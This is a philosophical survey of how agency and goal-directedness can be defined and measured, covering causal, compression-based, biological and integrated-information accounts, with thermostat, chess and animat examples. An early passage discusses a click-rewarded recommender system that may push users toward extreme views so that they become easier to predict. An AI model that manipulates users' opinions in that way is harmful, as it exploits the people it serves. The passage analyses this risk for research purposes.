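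In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) allow a coarse model to stand in for a detailed one if every intervention that translates from the detailed model to the coarse one has the same results in both. They prove that the one-agent diagram meets this condition. So the program as a whole is an agent that aims at reward, even though it contains two agents that don't.

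Because a constant utility function fits any behaviour, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also prove, under a technical condition, that a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of the parts that make up its decision never respond to anything, as with a pile of inert rocks.

A diagram can mislead by leaving out an agent, as with the actor and critic, or by leaving out the mechanisms. A system that recommends articles and is rewarded for clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. The usual analysis suggested that the system would then have no reason to change anyone's opinions. But developers commonly fit such models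 to past clicks, so the way recommendations change people's opinions affects the model, and through it the system's policy. On this reading, the system does adapt to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as the test of whether it is trying to influence them. The ordinary diagram, which omits the mechanisms, is the same whether or not the system adapts in this way.

### The line between mechanisms and ordinary variables

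Ryan Carey, commenting on the post that announced Kenton and colleagues' definition, thought the definition worked well once someone had neatly divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. A physical system doesn't come with that division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

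Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables, but replied that repeated games provide a natural one. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. The program's policy in the second round depends on which option it chose in the first and what that option paid. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the diagram, an arrow remains from the options' odds to the second policy. We can then merge the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two policies into another. A mechanism is whatever carries over from round to round, while ordinary variables take new values each time.

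This answer works well for mice and gamblers, but Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, points out that people can change their policy after a single event. A driver who passes a bad accident may slow down from that minute on. An ordinary variable has then changed a mechanism in the middle of a round, and other people may be counting on that change. Leventov also thinks the paper divides ordinary variables from mechanisms inconsistently. For instance, it treats the recommender's model of the user as an ordinary variable, although he thinks it is clearly a mechanism. Reflexes and ants raise a different problem, because they mostly don't adapt during their own lifetime. Everitt responds by including the evolution that shaped them, just as the paper classifies a thermostat or a program that has finished learning as an agent only together with the process that made it.

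### Experiments that nobody can run

Even with an agreed division, someone has to carry out the interventions. An economist can't set the price sensitivity of a whole country's customers and wait for a firm to adjust, let alone do this for every combination of other circumstances. Leventov argues that if we can't intervene on a mechanism and know about it only through the variable it controls, it is a product of the modeller's imagination. This fits the paper's own advice that modellers should be clear about how to measure and change every variable, including the mechanisms.

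In the comments on the post, one of the paper's authors replied that the work's main value is conceptual. No algorithm can yet list the agents in a given environment, but knowing which experiment would settle whether something is an agent makes arguments about agents more precise, even if nobody runs it. Sometimes knowing the experiment is enough. In the rock example, we can tell what would happen without widening the pipe.

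A subsystem can adapt to a change only if it knows about it. The firm changes its price only if it finds out about its customers, and the mouse has to learn that the ice has changed. We can tell a person about a change, but we may not know how to inform a less familiar system. If such a system doesn't respond, it may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change. A response that meets both tests is therefore much better evidence for agency than a lack of response is against it.

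### Agency by degrees

The algorithm draws an arrow for any change in behaviour, however small, so it treats a mouse that becomes one per cent more likely to go left when the cheese moves the same as one that switches completely. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object to this and to the need to label the mechanisms by hand. Two of them, Matt MacDermott and Everitt, had also worked on the definition they criticise.

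Their own measure is how much better we can predict a choice by assuming it serves some goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on. It scores 0 if it moves at random, about 0.28 bits if it heads for the cheese four times out of five, and 1 bit if it always does.

This allows for degrees again but drops the interventions, so the score depends on the situations the mouse happens to be in. If the cheese is always by the window, "it wants cheese" and "it wants to be by the window" predict the mouse's behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

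*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulated doctor who treats patients for two diseases. An observer who can't see the diseases, but can cure them and watch how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, can work out how common each combination of diseases is and which disease causes the other. The observer could still identify the causes quite accurately when the doctor made fairly serious mistakes, so such methods don't need to assume that agents are perfect.

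Jørgensen and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and still use interventions to test for it. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their country should pollute. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and test whether treating each country as a single agent with a simple utility function predicts the new pollution levels. With median voting, the error is 89 per cent smaller than when always predicting the old levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, the error is 9 per cent larger than that baseline. A country with median voting therefore behaves much more like an agent, at least for utility functions of the form they chose. A country that consistently pursued a different kind of goal might also score badly.

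## Whether very simple systems can be agents

The commenter who proposed the predictive definition in 2015 added that very simple systems can't have much agency, because if a short description covers the entire system, attributing motives to it can't improve on that description much. Stones and thermostats would then have little or no agency, and we wouldn't have to examine them one by one.

### The most a goal can save

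The commenter didn't spell out the argument, but we can reconstruct it in terms of bits. Suppose a system's agency is the number of bits we save by describing it through a goal instead of mechanically:

agency = *L*(shortest mechanical description) − *L*(shortest description by a goal)

Each description's length includes the bits needed to correct its errors. Since no description is shorter than zero bits, the saving can't exceed the length of the mechanical description. If 12 bits describe everything a system does, describing it by a goal can save at most 12 bits.

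For this to work, "simple" has to refer to the total length, not just the length of the rule. The person who presses the dam's four buttons at random follows a very short rule, but recording 100 presses takes another 200 bits. The limit is therefore more than 200 bits, even though no goal saves any bits.

The total also depends on how much behaviour we are describing. A juror's single vote takes only one bit to describe, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of case against compression. They treat the limit as a defect of the method, while the commenter treats it as a result about simple systems. Both can be right, because the juror has a short record but isn't a simple system. A description of how she would vote on any possible evidence would be very long, whereas a thermostat's response to any temperature can be described in one line.

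Even 12 bits can be strong evidence that a system is an agent. In the grid experiment of Orseau and colleagues, describing the path straight to the magenta balloon by its goal saved about 10 bits, which gave odds of 940 to 1 that the system was an agent. With 12 bits, the odds would be 4,096 to 1. So the limit applies to how much agency a simple thing has, and we can still be almost certain that it is an agent.

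### Bits saved or share saved

The limit disappears if we measure agency by the share of the description that a goal saves. The two small systems in the table below are invented, and the chess program is the one from the hypothetical 100-move game. For the chess program, we use the plain list of its moves in place of a mechanical description.

| System | Bits without a goal | Bits with a goal | Bits saved | Share saved |
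|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small system A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Small system B | 12 | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Chess program | 491 | 208 | 283 | 58% |

The chess program has about 31 times as much agency as system B when agency is measured in bits, but less when it is measured as a share. The commenter's definition of agency as "the degree to which" good models work in a certain way fits either measure.

One reason to prefer the share of bits saved over the number is that the number keeps growing as the record gets longer, so the chess program would seem to become more of an agent with every game even though it had not changed. The share levels off at about 68 per cent once the record is long enough that the 50 bits for stating the goal hardly affect it.

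But for small systems, the share depends heavily on the description language. If another language needs 8 bits instead of 3 to state system B's goal, the system's share drops from 75 to 33 per cent. Five extra bits lower the chess program's share only from 58 to 57 per cent. On this measure, a very simple system may have a lot of agency, but we can't say how much with any confidence. This is a weaker claim than the commenter's.

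### Short programs that take too long to run

The reconstruction also ignores the time it takes to use a description. A program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game to its end and choosing a move that leads to the best result it can force. The instructions for this fit on a few pages. If someone already has the rules of chess, describing the program as playing to win saves them only the instructions for the search, so the program has little agency by this measure.

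But nobody could use those few pages to predict a move. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means checking about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences. At a billion sequences per second, that would take about 11 trillion years. But someone who knows only that the program plays to win can tell immediately that it is very unlikely to lose to a beginner.

Hutter's AIXI is an even clearer counterexample. Its definition takes a few lines of mathematics, and those lines already state that it picks the action with the highest expected reward. There is almost nothing left for a description by its goal to save. On the reconstructed measure, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent therefore has almost no agency. (AIXI has a short definition but not a short program, since no computer could run it. The search program avoids this complication because a computer could run it in principle.)

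McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argues that describing a machine by its beliefs and wants is sometimes correct and sometimes necessary. If we have a program's complete code, we could predict its behavior without any concept of belief by simulating the program and its environment. But the simulation might be "a billion times too slow", and we usually can't observe the program's current state. When a shared computer won't run a user's program, for example, the explanation may be that the system "believes" the user has no quota left. A technician can often test this explanation while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

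McCarthy also imagines robots that live in the Game of Life. Every robot knows the very short rule that governs their world and can carry a complete record of the starting grid. They still can't predict one another by simulation, because a simulation inside the grid runs more slowly than the grid itself. No cleverer method could work for every grid either, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy concludes that a successful robot has to assume the others will do what they believe will achieve their goals. He says he has no idea how to prove this.

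One could try to save the commenter's proposition by penalizing mechanical descriptions for computing time, as Orseau and colleagues suggest. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the penalty for looking 20 turns ahead is about 98 bits. That is very small for a computation that takes 11 trillion years, since a single page of program text takes around 20,000 bits. A steeper penalty would better reflect how useless the description is, but the right steepness depends on how much computing the observer can do.

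It seems better to restrict the proposition to systems that are both short to describe and quick to simulate. This excludes the search program but still covers the stone and the thermostat, which are probably the kind of system the commenter had in mind.

A complex system is not necessarily an agent. Its long mechanical description leaves room for a goal to save many bits, but often no goal does. McCarthy observes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars. In the grid experiment, the path of 100 random moves had the longest mechanical description of the six paths, and no goal shortened it.

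### The stone and the thermostat

Nearly every definition of agency excludes a falling stone. Orseau and colleagues point out that someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. A stone thrown upwards even starts by moving away from the ground. Newton's laws predict the whole path with no further explanation.

The causal definition, on which an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects, also excludes stones. A stone falls the same way whether there is grass or a greenhouse below it. McCarthy excludes stones on the grounds that, when several ascriptions of beliefs explain a thing's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with the fewest beliefs. We can explain why a stone lies still without ascribing any beliefs to it.

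The thermostat is much harder to classify. Orseau and colleagues compare the mechanical rule "if temperature is below the command, start heating" with the goal of keeping the temperature close to the command. They consider the two about equally simple, which puts the thermostat on the border between devices and agents. Describing it by its goal then saves roughly zero bits, as for small system A in the table.

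This leaves some doubt about how much agency the thermostat has on the predictive definition. The commenter asked how far good models predict a system through its effects, but didn't require those models to be shorter than the others. The thermostat has two good models, and one of them works through the effect on the room. It could therefore have a middling degree of agency, contrary to the commenter's proposition. To exclude the thermostat, the commenter would have to add the requirement used for the ray of light, that a goal must improve on the mechanical description.

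Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone changed a thermostat's heater so that it cooled the room. The existing thermostat would switch the heater on because the room was cold, and then leave it on while the room got colder. Because it wouldn't adapt to the change, the thermostat isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

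They apply the same reasoning to programs that learn from rewards. During training, such a program changes its policy in response to the effects of its actions. After training, the policy is usually frozen, and most of these programs would behave differently only if someone retrained them in a different environment. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

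The two definitions disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues count it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would put it in the same class as the thermostat because the frozen network, like the stored table of chess moves, couldn't adapt to reversed rules. The more useful answer depends on what we want to know. An opponent in an ordinary game should assume that the network is trying to win, but someone who plans to use it under new rules should not.

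Including the creation process makes it very easy for something to count as part of an agent. A stone and the person who throws it adapt together: if a greenhouse is in the way, she throws the stone somewhere else. But she does all the adapting, and she was an agent before she picked up the stone. Kenton and colleagues consider the dependence on a creator an insight rather than a drawback, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This explains why the thermostat's rule suits the room so well. It gives us less reason to call the thermostat itself an agent. A person, unlike the thermostat, can adapt to a strange heater without being redesigned.

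A slightly better thermostat could adapt. Suppose it checks the temperature ten minutes after switching the heater on and, if the room has got colder, swaps its "on" and "off" signals. This thermostat takes only a line or two more to describe, but it changes its rule because of what its actions cause. If the swap counts as a change of policy, the thermostat is an agent on the causal definition. Someone could instead treat the check and the swap as parts of one longer, fixed rule, in which case the thermostat is not an agent on that definition.

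The causal definition doesn't support the commenter's proposition. Under that definition, a system is an agent if it responds to changes in the effects of its actions, and a very short mechanism can do that.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

McCarthy defends ascribing beliefs and a goal to an ordinary thermostat. His example turns the heat off when the room is one degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is one degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He ascribes none about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat's goal is that the room should be OK.

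Ascribing beliefs and a goal to a thermostat passes McCarthy's tests. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal. He concedes that we can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he makes the claim partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

His main argument for its usefulness is that thermostats measure and represent temperature in many different ways, while the three beliefs and the goal stay the same. A single thermostat may be simple, but a full account of all the different mechanisms would be long, and one short description in terms of beliefs and a goal covers them all.

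However, a mechanical rule can also cover thermostats with different parts. "It switches the heater on when the room is cold" is true whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a microchip. McCarthy's argument shows that we can ignore the parts inside, but not that we need beliefs to describe what thermostats do. A goal would describe them better than the rule if they were more varied, with some controlling heaters, others controlling coolers and others opening windows. The heater rule would then fail for many of them, but all of them would still keep the room at the right temperature.

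Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat may also help when something breaks. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and attempts distinguishes a wrong measurement from a failed action, which helps whoever has to fix it. But an engineer could make the same distinction by speaking of a faulty sensor and a stuck valve, so this doesn't show much about the thermostat's own agency either.

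McCarthy later compared leaving simple cases such as thermostats out of a theory of belief to starting the numbers at two. Nobody needs a number to count no things or one thing, but arithmetic works better with zero and one. Similarly, a theory of belief could be simpler if it included thermostats, even if nobody needed the theory to understand them. This is a reasonable argument for a theory in which beliefs come in degrees, but it doesn't show whether a thermostat has a minimal belief or none.

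López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a reason not to ascribe a goal to the thermostat. They argue that a user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, whereas an organism's parts work to maintain the organism that keeps them working. If we call something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it prefers, we lose the distinction between norms a system generates itself and norms imposed on it. Keeping a room at 20 °C benefits the owner, and failing to heat it does not harm the thermostat, but a bacterium dies if it fails to find food.

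This reply is fairly convincing about norms, but where a single goal comes from doesn't determine whether something is an agent. A taxi driver gets her destination from the passenger but is still an agent. She also has aims of her own, such as getting paid, while the thermostat seems to have none. McCarthy could accept all this and still say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, because he was asking whether such a description expresses something true about the machine.

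### Lower thresholds from physics

Other definitions require much less of an agent than having aims of its own. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that processes information by modelling its environment and uses the result in later interactions. Sorting what it receives from the environment into categories is enough to count as modelling.

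A thermostat seems to meet this condition easily, since it sorts temperatures into too cold, too hot and OK and acts accordingly. Much smaller things may meet it too. An elementary particle with no parts can't be an agent on this account, because it has no internal structure to organise information with. But four electrons can have enough structure, and Barzegar and colleagues think even a single electron could count in principle, if it can categorise its surroundings by its position and spin.

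Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how we describe it. An atom can qualify if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we treat it as a single unit. Having several interacting parts is not enough, since the system must also organise information and use it.

Barzegar and colleagues concede that it is counterintuitive to call one or two electrons agents. They suggest either distinguishing higher levels of agency or raising the threshold. At successively higher levels, a system has feedback loops between its models, takes its own history into account, and imagines situations it has never encountered. Distinguishing these levels makes the low threshold easier to accept, because an electron and a person would be very different kinds of agent.

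They consider their account a compromise. They read the physicist Carlo Rovelli's notion of agency as covering every interacting physical system, and object that this leaves no clear reason to distinguish agency from interaction. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the electron, because saying that it "categorises" its surroundings adds little to saying that its position and spin affect how it interacts with them.

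The stone could also be a problem for Barzegar and colleagues' account of agency. When rain enters a crack in the stone and freezes, the crack widens, and the next rain gets in further. The stone has stored a trace of past winters, and the trace affects what happens to it in the next one. Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to organise information as well as store it, but if an electron can do that, it is hard to explain why a cracked stone can't.

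### Higher thresholds from biology

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set a much higher threshold. They require three things of an agent:

- Individuality: it distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer's having to decide what belongs to it.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- Normativity: it regulates this activity according to norms.

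They combine these conditions in the idea of a self-maintaining organisation that helps to keep itself going by adjusting its exchanges with the environment.

What makes something the source of an action is hard to define exactly. Checking what supplies the energy helps in some cases but not all. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane does the work itself, whereas a cell that bursts because too much water flows in does not. But when a bird glides, the wind supplies almost all the energy and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding to a target certainly looks like something the bird does.

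One could instead use statistics to check whether changes inside the system regularly come before changes in its relation to the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues don't think this is enough either, partly because such measures often assume that the statistical pattern stays the same over time. They also hold that an agent has to act as a whole rather than be driven by a single part. This would seem to exclude one of the puzzling cases they raise at the start, the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from within the patient's body but aren't something the patient does.

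A thermostat does not meet the criteria of individuality and norms, because its owner decides what belongs to the heating system and what temperature is right. Many robots fail for similar reasons. Their parts hold together mechanically and they may perform well, but a designer or observer sets the standard for their performance.

Barandiaran and colleagues consider even minimal proto-cells, living chemical systems more basic than any modern cell, a clear example of genuine agency. A proto-cell is biologically primitive, but a full description of its chemistry would be much longer than a thermostat's. They don't restrict agency to living organisms, so an artificial system with the right organisation could qualify too. In their account, complexity matters only because a system needs some chemistry, or something that serves the same function, to maintain itself.

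Barzegar and colleagues find the notion of norms in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition stronger than a minimal account of agency needs. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite the same definition as an example of a broad approach that identifies agency with robust goal-directedness or adaptive self-stabilisation. They consider such criteria too permissive; a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. This criticism seems somewhat unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require individuality and norms as well as stability.

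López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that people often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen, and this anticipation comes from its own organisation. It is open-ended if it can change the range of possibilities available to it, including the norms that define its survival.

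The source of a system's anticipation matters. A thermostat on a timer warms the bedroom before the owner wakes up, but only because the owner programmed the time. By contrast, an animal that stores food before winter prepares for something that its own survival depends on.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a provisional profile of several measurable signs of agency, rather than a single score. The signs include how a system anticipates, whether it can create new opportunities for action, and how it acquires skills that help it survive. The researchers want claims about agency to be testable, so that an experiment on a particular chemical system or cell could count against such a claim.

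If agency has several measures, two systems may not be comparable. Suppose one scores 3 for anticipation and 1 for acquiring skills, and the other scores the reverse. Neither has more agency unless someone decides how much each measure should count. Weighting the measures would produce a single number, as the commenter's definition does, but two systems with the same number could have very different abilities.

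## Where an agent's boundary lies and who decides

Under the predictive definition, a chess program has much agency only while it is connected to a game. The commenter who proposed the definition in 2015 made the same point about a component of an AI, which may have high agency inside the AI but lose most of it without its tools. The part itself doesn't change in either case, so one might conclude that the agency belongs to the part and its surroundings together.

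Agency can depend on a system's surroundings and still belong to the system alone. Similarly, an astronaut weighs about six times as much on Earth as on the Moon, but the weight belongs to the astronaut, not to the astronaut and the Earth together. Assigning agency to a chess program and the game together would also give worse predictions, because the game includes the opponent. If the program plays White, the model would treat Black as trying to help White win, so it would fail to predict any good move Black makes.

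The astronaut's mass is the same everywhere, and one might want a measure of agency that is too. An obvious candidate is the number of bits saved by describing a system by its goal, averaged over many surroundings. In the hypothetical game of 100 moves, describing the program this way saved 283 bits. When the program is disconnected, it just waits, and describing it by a goal saves nothing. If half of the surroundings we count are chess games, the average is about 142 bits, and if one in a thousand is, it is about 0.3 bits. So the average depends mostly on which surroundings we count, much as POWER depends on which goals we average over.

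The commenter added in brackets that the program has high agency if we care about the outcome of the game. Caring about the outcome doesn't change how predictable the moves are, but perhaps a checkmate counts as a high-level effect only for someone who has a use for the concept. If so, the observer chooses which effects are high-level before counting any bits.

### Four choices

Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of agency in general. They claim that we can judge whether a system is an agent only after adopting a reference frame, a set of commitments that the system itself does not determine. They argue that each of the four conditions for agency requires its own commitment.

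Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to illustrate the boundary problem. When a person holds a stick, it may be part of what she acts and observes with or just another object around her, depending on what she is doing. Software has the same problem. If a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the entire network and the program's random-number generator, or only around the last few layers. Where we draw it can even change which policy is best. Abel and colleagues grant that the condition about boundaries may seem different from the others, because choosing a boundary is partly choosing which thing to ask about, and they don't want their argument to rest on it alone.

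An agent must also be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could describe falling over as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings is much more plausibly the source of its action. Abel and colleagues decide such cases using the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, who say that its results depend on the variables in the model. For example, the actor and critic are two agents in a detailed diagram and one agent in a coarser one.

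Goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, that we can't get by examining the thermostat or the rock.

To say whether a system adapts, we have to decide which changes count, as with the thermostat that swaps its own signals. A fixed rule that gives one action for each input adapts in the sense that its output changes with the input, but its response to any given input never changes.

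Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because each condition for agency does. They call their argument "purely philosophical" so far, and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

A proof would have to close two gaps. First, the conclusion is about every system, but most of the premises are about "many" or "nearly all" systems, and the one about the source of action is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases. Second, whether a system meets all the conditions together can stay the same across frames even if each condition varies. Suppose there were only two frames. In one, a stone has a goal but isn't the source of its motion, and in the other it is the source of its motion but has no goal. Both conditions depend on the frame, yet the stone isn't an agent in either. The argument therefore works only if the observer can combine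 the choices fairly freely, which is plausible but has to be shown.

### Whether any choice will do

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples support this quite well if "arbitrary" means that the system alone doesn't determine the frame. The word could also mean that no frame is better than any other, but that doesn't follow.

Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. This causes no difficulty, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one number into the other. There is no known way to convert a judgement of agency from one frame to another, so in that respect the dependence is more serious for agency.

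Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. This works well on some of their examples. The description "It always sets 20 °C" predicts the broken thermostat's behavior as well as any goal does and is at least as short, so attributing a goal adds nothing. Attributing to a rock the wish to convince us that it is a rock adds nothing either.

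It also works fairly well for the random-number generator. Suppose the chess program uses random numbers to pick one of the three best moves. With the generator inside the boundary, we can't predict which of the three it will pick, and the goal saves 283 of 491 bits. With the generator outside, the random numbers are inputs that a model may use. If it takes another 10 bits to state how a number determines the choice, then a total of 60 bits is enough to predict every move, which saves 431 bits. So the degree of agency depends heavily on the boundary. But the program counts as an agent either way, and it would be hard to find a sensible boundary that made the goal of winning useless for predicting its moves.

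Predictive power can rule out many frames and still leave more than one, because observers may want to predict different things or describe them in different languages. A thermostat's goal and its mechanical rule predict its behavior about equally well, so it may be an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another.

### What the mouse wants

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their main targets is MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives a score of zero to a mouse that moves at random.

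Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern mazes in which the mouse's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese, or if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every strategy is equally good. The measure gives zero in such cases, which seems right for a measure of how useful a goal is for prediction. But as they point out, zero is also the most that any mouse could score there, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants unobtainable cheese from one that wants nothing.

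A harder problem is how finely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Perhaps it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. In an ordinary maze, all these goals predict the same turns. An experimenter can tell some of them apart, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different kind, but there will always be a more detailed goal she hasn't tested. This is a good reason to doubt that the mouse has one exact goal, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has any, since every goal on the list predicts its turns better than chance.

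Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They use this example to argue that a goal lies partly in the environment. If someone moved the mouse to a house full of lemons, it would probably go for the lemons, although nothing in its head had changed. Its goal depends on its surroundings, as the chess program's agency does.

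Other animals also make the measurement difficult, because the measure assumes that nobody else's decisions influence the mouse. When two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, one may walk away from it as a bluff, so each has to reason about the other's reasoning. The exact methods for such cases take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be well defined even if nobody can calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard remark that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

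Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. This evidence is rather weak because, as they acknowledge, the program may have been bad at extracting the information from the numbers. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal. If it does, one could probably identify the goal by giving the network points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly.

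Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a more modest view, that these measures are useful tools as long as people state their assumptions. The predictive definition requires something similar, since it too gives a definite number only after observers agree on a boundary and a language.

### Borders in the system itself

It would still be better if something about the system determined the boundary. Counting the bits that a goal saves isn't enough to determine it. Two chess programs in two unrelated games together save 566 bits, twice as many as one, so an observer who wanted the largest saving would draw the boundary around every chess program in the world. She needs a quantity that drops when she adds something unrelated.

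Biehl's working definition of an agent is a distinguished entity inside a strictly larger system that perceives, acts and is goal-directed. "Strictly larger" means that the agent is never everything that exists, even for a moment. He first looks for the entities, which are patterns whose parts make one another more probable.

For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, Biehl compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. Suppose two halves each occur with probability 1/4 and occur together with probability 1/8. Independent halves would occur together with probability 1/16, so the ratio is 2, or 1 bit. Biehl takes the lowest value over all divisions. A pattern that includes an unrelated coin toss therefore doesn't count as an entity, because separating the coin toss from the rest gives a ratio of 1, or 0 bits.

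These patterns extend through time as well as space, which helps in tracking the identity of gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that treats each moment separately can't determine whether it is the first, the second or a new one. A pattern that covers the time before, during and after the collision already specifies which glider it is.

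Biehl's definition of an agent is unfinished because he doesn't define goal-directedness. He also calculated his entities only for very simple systems with two variables. He says a final definition should predict when agents will appear, for example when a bacterium will emerge in a beaker of chemicals, and his own is still far from doing this.

Integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness, offers another way to find boundaries. In a network of elements that affect one another, the present state of some elements limits what states the others could have been in a moment ago and could be in a moment later. To calculate Φ (phi), one divides the network in two, disables the connections from one side to the other, and measures how much these limits change. Φ is the smallest change that any such division produces.

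If A sends signals to B and B sends them to C, but nothing comes back, then C has no connections to the others. Disabling connections in that direction therefore changes nothing, and Φ is zero. If A and B each copy the other's last state, every division changes something, so Φ is positive. A group of elements has a causal border if adding or removing any element would lower its Φ. Adding an unrelated element lowers it to zero.

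*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) applied this to animats, simulated creatures whose brains consist of a few on-off elements. Blocks fell towards them one at a time, and they had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. After 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, 13 of 50 populations contained animats that made no mistakes. Six of these 13 had evolved feedback connections.

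Albantakis compared two of the perfect brains. In one, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors, so it had no causal border. She considers any boundary drawn inside it arbitrary. The other had two hidden elements that affected each other, and its causal border enclosed only those two. It excluded the sensors because they received nothing from the rest of the brain, and the motors because they sent nothing back.

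Under the predictive definition, the two animats are equally good agents, because "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both perfectly. Albantakis thinks the difference between them matters for whether a goal means anything to the animat itself. That may be true, but whether an observer should use the goal to predict the animat is a separate question.

Observers also have to choose a level of detail, and Φ might provide a way to do that too. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) describes an animat that got 97.7 per cent of its trials right on a harder task. Its brain consisted of 72 logic gates, which can also be described as two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements, A, B and C. The border enclosed A, B and C, or equivalently the 43 gates inside them. Φ was only 0.032 for the gates and higher for the three elements,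 so the coarser description was better by this standard.

To move left, the animat had to switch one motor on and leave the other off. Albantakis and colleagues found a cause for this combination only at the coarser level. At the level of gates, they found a cause for each motor's state but none for the two together. However, they had designed the gates to reproduce a seven-element network they already knew. They also couldn't check every smaller group of gates or every other way of grouping them, so some other border might have had a higher Φ.

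An agent's boundary may also depend on how strongly its parts are connected. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) describes a model with two regions, an "agent" that can regulate itself through internal feedback and an environment connected to it in both directions. When the connections between the regions are weak, the agent alone can be more integrated than the two together, but when they are stronger, the combination is more integrated. If a person and a stick work like this, the stick becomes part of the person when the two affect each other strongly enough, regardless of where an observer would draw the boundary.

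One can also measure how far a system's actions are caused from within, at least once someone has fixed its boundary. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) traced the causes of animats' movements through up to 15 earlier steps. Among successful animats, those with one sensor relied more on their hidden elements than those that did the same task with two, presumably because they had to remember what they couldn't see. Juel and colleagues took as given which elements made up each animat. They say that a proper definition of agency would have to identify those elements, and suggest combining their method with causal borders.

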